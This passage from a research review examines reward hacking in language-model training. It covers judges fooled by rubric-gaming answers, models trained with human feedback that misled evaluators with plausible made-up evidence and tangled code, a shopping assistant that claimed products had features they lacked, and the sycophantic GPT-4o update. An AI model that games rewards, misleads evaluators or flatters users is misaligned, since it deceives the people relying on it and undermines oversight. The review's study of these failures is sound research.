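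### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Having three expensive models grade every checkpoint is often impractical. Mahmoud and his co-authors propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives those responses, both with the rubric in its instructions (ℓ_with) and without it (ℓ_without).
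3. Average ℓ_without − ℓ_with over all the responses.

If the averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.2. The gap is normally negative because responses written with the rubric are less probable without it. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such responses without the rubric. The gap with its sign reversed estimates the KL divergence per token between the model's behaviour with and without the rubric.

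Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. When the weak judge was used for training, the gap stalled or reversed midway, while that judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The gap works as a guide because the model writes good responses when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored those responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, about twice the best score without the rubric.

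The diagnostic measures only how closely the model follows the rubric, so it cannot detect a flaw in the rubric itself. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric rated the answers worse than before.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To separate rubric omissions from judge errors, the team had the same three panel models compare two sets of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

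| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that a response could meet by including a fact, disclaimer or style feature carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

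Across checkpoints, responses to the same prompt that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from the responses being longer. This is only a correlation, and the team did not test whether changing the rubric's balance would prevent the decline.

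The comparison without a rubric was not neutral, because the judges were instructed to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer. More open instructions might have favoured the original model less. The overall score also fell much less on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41. Avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the rubric weight in HealthBench, though the model did not train on those rubrics.

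Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### When easy points make up for missing advice

The way a rubric combines its criteria can also cause problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics in four areas, with three runs in each, and had two judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

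| Area | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The gains carried over almost completely in writing but did not carry over in medicine. In science, the result depends on which second judge is used. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with known answers, rose from 41.1% to 44.7%, so the training probably helped, though a test of final answers cannot show whether the explanations improved.

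In medicine, the model's score on HealthBench's case-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria check whether an answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets, so a change of judge cannot explain the difference.

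When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can miss the main decision and make up the points with easier material. To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the effect of the deletion was no larger than noise.

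The researchers then grouped the same criteria and gave credit only when a response met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit if the response has a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. Two other proposals also address the rubric. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) balances a rubric's dimensions to counter exploitation that a rising total score can hide, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

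### Following two judges through training

*Rubric Dropout* used two judges to catch early gains that later disappear. Every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the same responses to benchmark questions outside the training data. The stronger judge served as the gold model. It cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for scoring every training response.

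In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the gold score fell after about step 240 while the training judge's score kept rising, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. With rubric rewards, the gold score can thus rise and then fall, as it does in the gold-model curves for learned reward models.

A constant bias cannot explain this divergence. Suppose the training judge's average score is Q + b and the gold judge's is Q + c, where Q is the true average quality. If b and c are constant, the gap between the scores stays at b − c, so one cannot fall while the other rises.

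A judge's average bias can change even if its preferences stay fixed, because the responses change. Suppose the training judge adds 10 points to any answer with headings. If the share of answers with headings grows from 10% to 90%, its average bias grows from 1 point to 9. The gold judge's bias can also change. If it takes 10 points off for headings, its curve will fall by 8 points even when quality stays the same. Diverging curves therefore show that at least one judge's error is changing, but they don't show which judge's.

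Results on individual criteria suggest that the training judge was too lenient. At step 600 it passed 87.7% of the medical criteria, while the gold judge passed 48.7%. Only 2.5% of criteria passed with the gold judge but failed with the training judge. Late responses also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests a real loss of quality. In science, every late response hit the length limit, so unfinished answers may account for part of the fall, as in the legal-reasoning experiment.

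### Removing criteria at random

Rubric dropout is meant to make such shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, the method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A fixed template that satisfies "well-organised" earns nothing for it on steps that omit that criterion. The table shows the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

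| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. With half the criteria removed, the science score still fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, removing about 60% of the criteria left the late score slightly below that of ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Stopping ordinary training in medicine at its peak would have given a better score than the late average of any dropout run, but finding the peak requires the gold judge.

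The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, both with about half the criteria removed, had late gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, while ordinary training scored 23.2%. The science gains for the larger model are more convincing, although they too come from single runs.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout removes similar criteria as a group, so all three disappear together 50% of the time. It improved the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the team's six comparisons. The largest gain came from a comparison that used the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs, and ordinary dropout did better in the other pair of runs.

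Developers can also train with several judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of judge alone had a large effect on results and that a plain average of judges did no better than the best single one. Giving confident judges more weight and discarding responses on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better than any judge used individually on HealthBench and GPQA Diamond.

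### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when the model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem easier to study by adding one known bias to the reward:

reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 b

Here b is 1 if a response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. In six of the eight feature-dataset pairs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off.

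The team dated the start of exploitation to the step that showed both a clear gap between the total and clean scores and frequent use of the feature in high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good responses than in poor ones.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
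| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner when it was more closely associated with good answers. The covariance formula for light optimisation leads to the same expectation. If a share p of responses already has the feature, and their clean scores average D points higher than the rest, the feature's frequency initially grows in proportion to

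p(1 − p)(D + 0.5)

A negative D slows this growth, and a very small p almost stops it. Rarity may therefore explain why exploitation did not occur in the two settings (blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the set format on HealthBench). The researchers also suggest this explanation.

The planted biases lowered scores on related benchmarks. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score there from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. In training on VerInstruct, the self-praise bias lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while the same model's score on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses in pairs, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has some of the same biases as the ones they planted. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges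 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found models that got high scores from a stronger judge and on Arena-Hard by misleading the judges, so a high score from a second judge doesn't prove that the responses are good.

Training logs can be used to detect reward exploitation without a second score. Wang's team built a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what the model is exploiting and searches for the step where the exploitation began. Without access to the clean scores, the agent came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of six runs. A simpler monitor that examined each checkpoint separately missed three of the six.

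### A gain that survived judges without a rubric

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Their reward combined a retrieval score with a rubric score for the query. The retrieval score measured whether the search found passages containing the answer. The rubric covered the question's intent, its key names and terms, specificity and clean wording.

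A separate model, which the training did not change, then answered each question from the retrieved passages. Two judges not used in training, OpenCompass and Mistral-7B, graded those answers without the rubric. Adding the rubric to the retrieval score in training raised the average grade from 0.743 to as much as 0.755 with three retrieved passages, and from 0.753 to as much as 0.762 with ten. Both judges gave higher grades at all three rubric weights tested.

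The trained model wrote only the query, so it could not easily raise the judges' scores through style. The judges also saw a reference answer, which gave them a firmer basis for grading than judges of open-ended medical advice usually have. But the gain is only about 0.1 points on the judges' ten-point scale and comes from single runs on a narrow task. The judges' comparison also had no untrained baseline, so it shows the benefit of adding the rubric to the retrieval reward, not of the training as a whole.

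## Do people notice the improvement?

Automatic metrics and judges stand in for people, so another check is to ask people directly. They sometimes notice a real improvement, but they can also approve of outputs that haven't improved or miss a gain that an answer key confirms.

### Piano music that listeners enjoyed more

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a small model that writes piano music as MIDI, a list of notes with their timing and loudness. A synthesiser turned each piece into sound, and Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on human ratings of ten-second clips, scored it. The scoring model rates content enjoyment, content usefulness, production quality and production complexity out of ten. The researchers used predicted enjoyment as the proxy reward and trained for 200 steps with a KL penalty.

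Predicted enjoyment rose, and so did the other three ratings. The trained model wrote more notes, played more of them at once and left fewer silent beats. It also used a wider range of pitch and loudness.

The rise in the other three ratings is weak evidence that the music improved, even weaker than agreement between separately built image metrics. All four ratings come from one model, so they probably share many of its errors. Production complexity reflects the number of components in the sound, so adding notes could raise it without improving the piece. The scoring model also gave ten seconds of silence 6.74 for production quality and 6.45 for usefulness, compared with 7.50 and 7.92 for a professional recording of a Chopin waltz. Playing the same ten pieces through different sampled instruments changed their average predicted enjoyment from 5.35 to 6.60. The trained model's pieces often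 scored higher than real performances by well-known pianists, which the researchers treat as a sign of the scoring model's limits.

The listening test is better evidence because the listeners played no part in the training. Fourteen people heard unlabelled excerpts of about ten seconds in random order, half from the original model and half from the trained one. Both models had been given the same 15 prompts. The listeners rated each excerpt from 1 to 10 in answer to the question "How much do you enjoy this audio?" The original model's excerpts averaged 4.08, and the trained model's scored 1.22 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83, p = 0.002). The researchers had removed eight ratings for prompts on which the original model produced silence, which probably made the difference smaller.

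All 14 listeners were researchers in the computer science department of one European university, and the team recruited whoever was available, so the result may not hold for other audiences. The reported analysis allows for differences between listeners but not between prompts, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. The estimated benefit varied between listeners with a standard deviation of 0.87. If it follows a normal distribution, about one listener in twelve would enjoy the original model's pieces more.

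The listeners also rated nearly the same quality that the reward predicts, on clips of the same length. The test therefore shows that the gain in predicted enjoyment carried over to new people. It cannot show whether a longer piece develops its ideas or holds together, because no clip given to the scorer or the listeners was longer than about ten seconds.

Jonason and his co-authors then trained for 1,000 steps, with and without the KL penalty. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces lost most of their variety and converged on similar patterns of notes. Nobody held a listening test for these versions. A test of single excerpts might have missed the problem, since a listener can enjoy one piece without knowing that the others are nearly the same. Detecting a loss of variety requires comparing many outputs.

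### Who is listening

The result of a listening test can depend on who the listeners are. *SymphonyGen* (He, Nan and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestral model to produce music resembling five pieces of video game music. The proxy reward, a similarity score calculated from the audio, rose from 0.589 to 0.726, and the main measure of dissonance fell by nearly half. But the average number of instrumental parts playing also fell, from 15.4 to 6.0.

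He et al. asked 32 people to rate music from the finished system and two older ones on a five-point scale. Listeners without a musical background clearly preferred the new system, rating it 3.55 for preference compared with 2.82 for the next best (p = 0.001). The ten listeners with a musical background rated it 3.10 and the next best 3.00, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.74). They suggest that trained listeners may tolerate more harmonic tension and pay more attention to structure. With only ten trained listeners, the study could have missed a moderate preference.

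The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The new system also had a different architecture, filtered its harmonies and avoided dissonant notes while composing. The team later added the number of active parts to the reward, which raised that number to 7.8 on average. Some participants in a second listening test then found the orchestration "too full".

### Approval without correctness

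In music, a listener's enjoyment is close to what the developer wants, but people can approve of a wrong answer to a factual question or an incorrect computer program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared ten reward models.

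The study had two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's unit tests. Each problem had about 34 of these tests, which automatically check a program by running it on given inputs.

For reading, the team trained one version against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team chose passing the two easiest unit tests as the proxy reward, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, slightly below the 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

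Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to assess each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups assessed outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
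|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. The team calculated it only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the rise cannot be due to a change in which questions the model answered correctly.

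Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the study, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, while approval rose by 9.4 points. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The readers and programmers are unlikely to have been careless. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

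The evaluators' comments suggest that wrong answers had become harder to recognise. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, and some of its arguments started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its made-up statistics more plausible. In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on running a few tests instead of following the logic. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clearer and evaluators could easily find the mistake.

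### Correctness without approval

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every unit test. Human evaluators then assessed answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the proxy rewards.

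In the reading task, the reward depended on the choice of answer but not on the argument for it. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and many readers said they were unsure, which the study did not count as approval. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the proxy rewards worked better than rewarding correct answers.

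*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a related effect, in which a language model, rather than people, rated legibility. Training on correctness alone lowered the legibility of a model's written reasoning by 2.1 points. Training on faithfulness, the degree to which a model uses the reasoning it writes, raised legibility by 1.5 points. These changes are small compared with the 94.1 scored by the paper's own method, but they fit the reading result, because a reward for the final answer does little to encourage clear explanations.

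### What later work found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on whether the original training setup was realistic. They found that the code had cut off the reading passages during training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage.

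The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was almost nothing to reward except a more persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original experiment with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out the text that had been missing before. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Access to the full passage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or prompts were enough to stop the decline.

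The reanalysis covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. People might still accept more of the corrected model's remaining mistakes. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't test a corrected version.

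Wen's team said the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also lack the time to check a long passage. That is true of some human feedback, though the original paper did not mention the truncation. The human results remain valid for the models the team trained, and people did accept more of those models' wrong answers. The study is much weaker evidence about how often a well-built training process would have this effect.

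Missing information cannot fully explain a later result from a simulated shop. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, the user wanted a certain feature, such as 5G. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not mention the feature.

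| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the feature was absent, the assistant had the correct information but usually contradicted it after training. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training seems to have made the model less likely to report what it knew, but not much more confused about the facts. These rates come from a small model in an artificial shop, and another language model classified the claims, so they don't show how often current assistants mislead customers. Still, a customer who rates the conversation before the product arrives can't yet know that the assistant was wrong.

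### Code that passes tests but not review

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses automatic tests to grade the changes, or patches, that AI systems write to fix real problems in software projects. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared these grades with the decisions of open-source maintainers, who choose which patches become part of a project.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI patches and decided whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers where a patch came from. It asked them to ignore missing tests because the AI systems hadn't been told to write any.

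The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so part of the rejection rate for AI patches reflects strictness or inconsistency in the reviews. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this correction, the models' average test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance score, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR's error estimates don't include the uncertainty in the human baseline, which is considerable because the baseline comes from only 47 patches. With sampling error alone, the true baseline could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

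Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored a project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. Other patches passed the tests even though they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, so in those cases the tests failed to measure whether the code worked.

The AI systems had one attempt at each problem, while human contributors usually revise their patches after reviewers comment. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it notes that newer models might do better.

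**Two measures can differ even when gains on one carry over fully to the other.** For example, after training, a model might pass the tests on 60% of problems while maintainers accept 36% of its patches, a gap of 24 points. If the figures before training were 40% and 16%, the whole 20-point gain carried over. If they were 40% and 36%, none of it did. METR's study cannot distinguish these cases because it did not compare the same model before and after optimisation for passing tests.

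Comparing successive models doesn't show whether optimising for tests also makes maintainers more likely to accept patches. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Even a clear trend could not be attributed to optimisation alone, because model size, data and training methods also changed. To measure carry-over, researchers would have to train one model to pass tests, then have maintainers review patches from before and after that training without knowing which were which.

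### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

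The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect, so the contribution of the thumbs ratings is unknown.

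Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

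The A/B tests were not fully independent of the training reward. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to get good ratings would do well in both training and testing. This is a form of metric interference, even though the A/B test used real users who had not supplied the training data.

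Asking users whether the model was objective might not have revealed the problem either. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, even one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. Yet participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University (2026). The harm appeared only when researchers asked participants what they intended to do next, such as whether they would apologise.

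Some users still valued GPT-4o's agreeable manner. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that users protested, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o each day. Their attachment to the model doesn't show whether its advice was good or bad.

The testers' unease was a better warning than the A/B tests, but we can't tell from one case how often such unease is a false alarm. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

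## Do gains on checkable tasks spread to other tasks?

Software can check answers to maths problems and many programming tasks, so developers can reward a model for being right without using a judge or human rater. They can then test whether its scores on other kinds of task rise too. Training on maths usually raises maths scores, but its effect on other tasks depends on the base model and on details of training and scoring. Part of the maths gain can come from something other than better reasoning.

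### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 openly available reasoning models on maths, other reasoning tasks and tasks that need little reasoning (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). Some models had been trained by reinforcement learning and others by imitation, which means learning to reproduce a stronger model's solutions. On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine imitation-trained models in the main comparison got worse overall, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved.

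The two groups had different starting points, however. Seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from models that already followed instructions well, while the other six all started from base models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the imitation-trained OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, went from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores were almost equal, but OpenThinker2-7B's higher starting score left more room for a drop.

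To remove this difference, Huan and her co-authors used both methods to train the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 maths problems. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. For imitation, the team generated solutions with a larger Qwen model and kept those with correct final answers. They trained one version on solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, and another on solutions from its ordinary mode.

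| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking | Imitation, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
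| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores. Imitation lowered several, sometimes drastically, but not necessarily because the model had lost knowledge. HaluEval requires a yes or no answer, so a score of 2.3 almost certainly means that the model rarely gave either. When asked to write a resignation email, an imitation-trained model deliberated about the instructions for more than 3,000 repetitive tokens and never wrote the email. It had learned to work in a way that suits hard maths problems, and did so regardless of the task.

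Reinforcement learning also changed the model less. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.283 for ordinary imitation.

### Recalculating the transferability index

Huan and colleagues summarise carry-over with a transferability index. For each benchmark, they calculate the relative gain:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average these gains within each group of four benchmarks, then compute

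index = 100 × average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in maths

A positive index means the other group improved along with maths. For the other reasoning benchmarks, the published index is +79.6 for reinforcement learning, +68.6 for thinking imitation and +741.5 for ordinary imitation. By this measure, ordinary imitation appears to transfer about nine times as well as reinforcement learning, even though it lowered the programming and medical scores.

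Recalculating the index from the scores in the table shows where the +741.5 comes from. For ordinary imitation, the average relative gains are

maths: (0.231 + 0.398 + 0.278 − 0.186)/4 = 0.180

other reasoning: (0.143 − 0.209 + 5.477 − 0.069)/4 = 1.335

and dividing 1.335 by 0.180 gives about 742, or 741.5 before rounding. The 5.477 is ACPBench, which rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Without it, the average for other reasoning is (0.143 − 0.209 − 0.069)/3 = −0.045, and the index is −25.

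| Training | Published index | Recalculated | Recalculated without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +79.6 | +83.9 | +15.0 |
| Imitation, thinking | +68.6 | +85.7 | −0.5 |
| Imitation, ordinary | +741.5 | +741.5 | −24.9 |

Two published indices don't match the published scores. The published average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks is 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

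The index exaggerates in two ways. Relative gains are very large when the starting score is low, so one benchmark can outweigh the other three. Dividing by the maths gain also inflates the scores of models that improved little in maths. Ordinary imitation had an average relative gain of only 0.18 in maths, compared with 1.76 for reinforcement learning, so the same gain on other tasks counts almost ten times as much for imitation.

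The index for tasks that need little reasoning has the same weakness. Reinforcement learning scores +29.3 on it, but only +4.6 when CoQA is excluded. Reinforcement learning still does better than imitation after these corrections, and the individual benchmark scores support this more clearly than the index does.

The ACPBench gain may be largely an artefact. All three kinds of training raised the score to between 65 and 70, although they had very different effects on programming. One explanation is that the base model could already answer many of the questions but did not give its answers in a form the scoring software recognised.

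### The same data with another base model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for that explanation in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. (They are a different team from the Cheng and colleagues who studied sycophancy.) They scored the same Qwen base model at 54.3 on ACPBench, not 10.7. Reinforcement learning on nearly the same maths problems raised its score to 66.1, a gain of 12 points instead of 55.

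The team also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same data. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Benchmark | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
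| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

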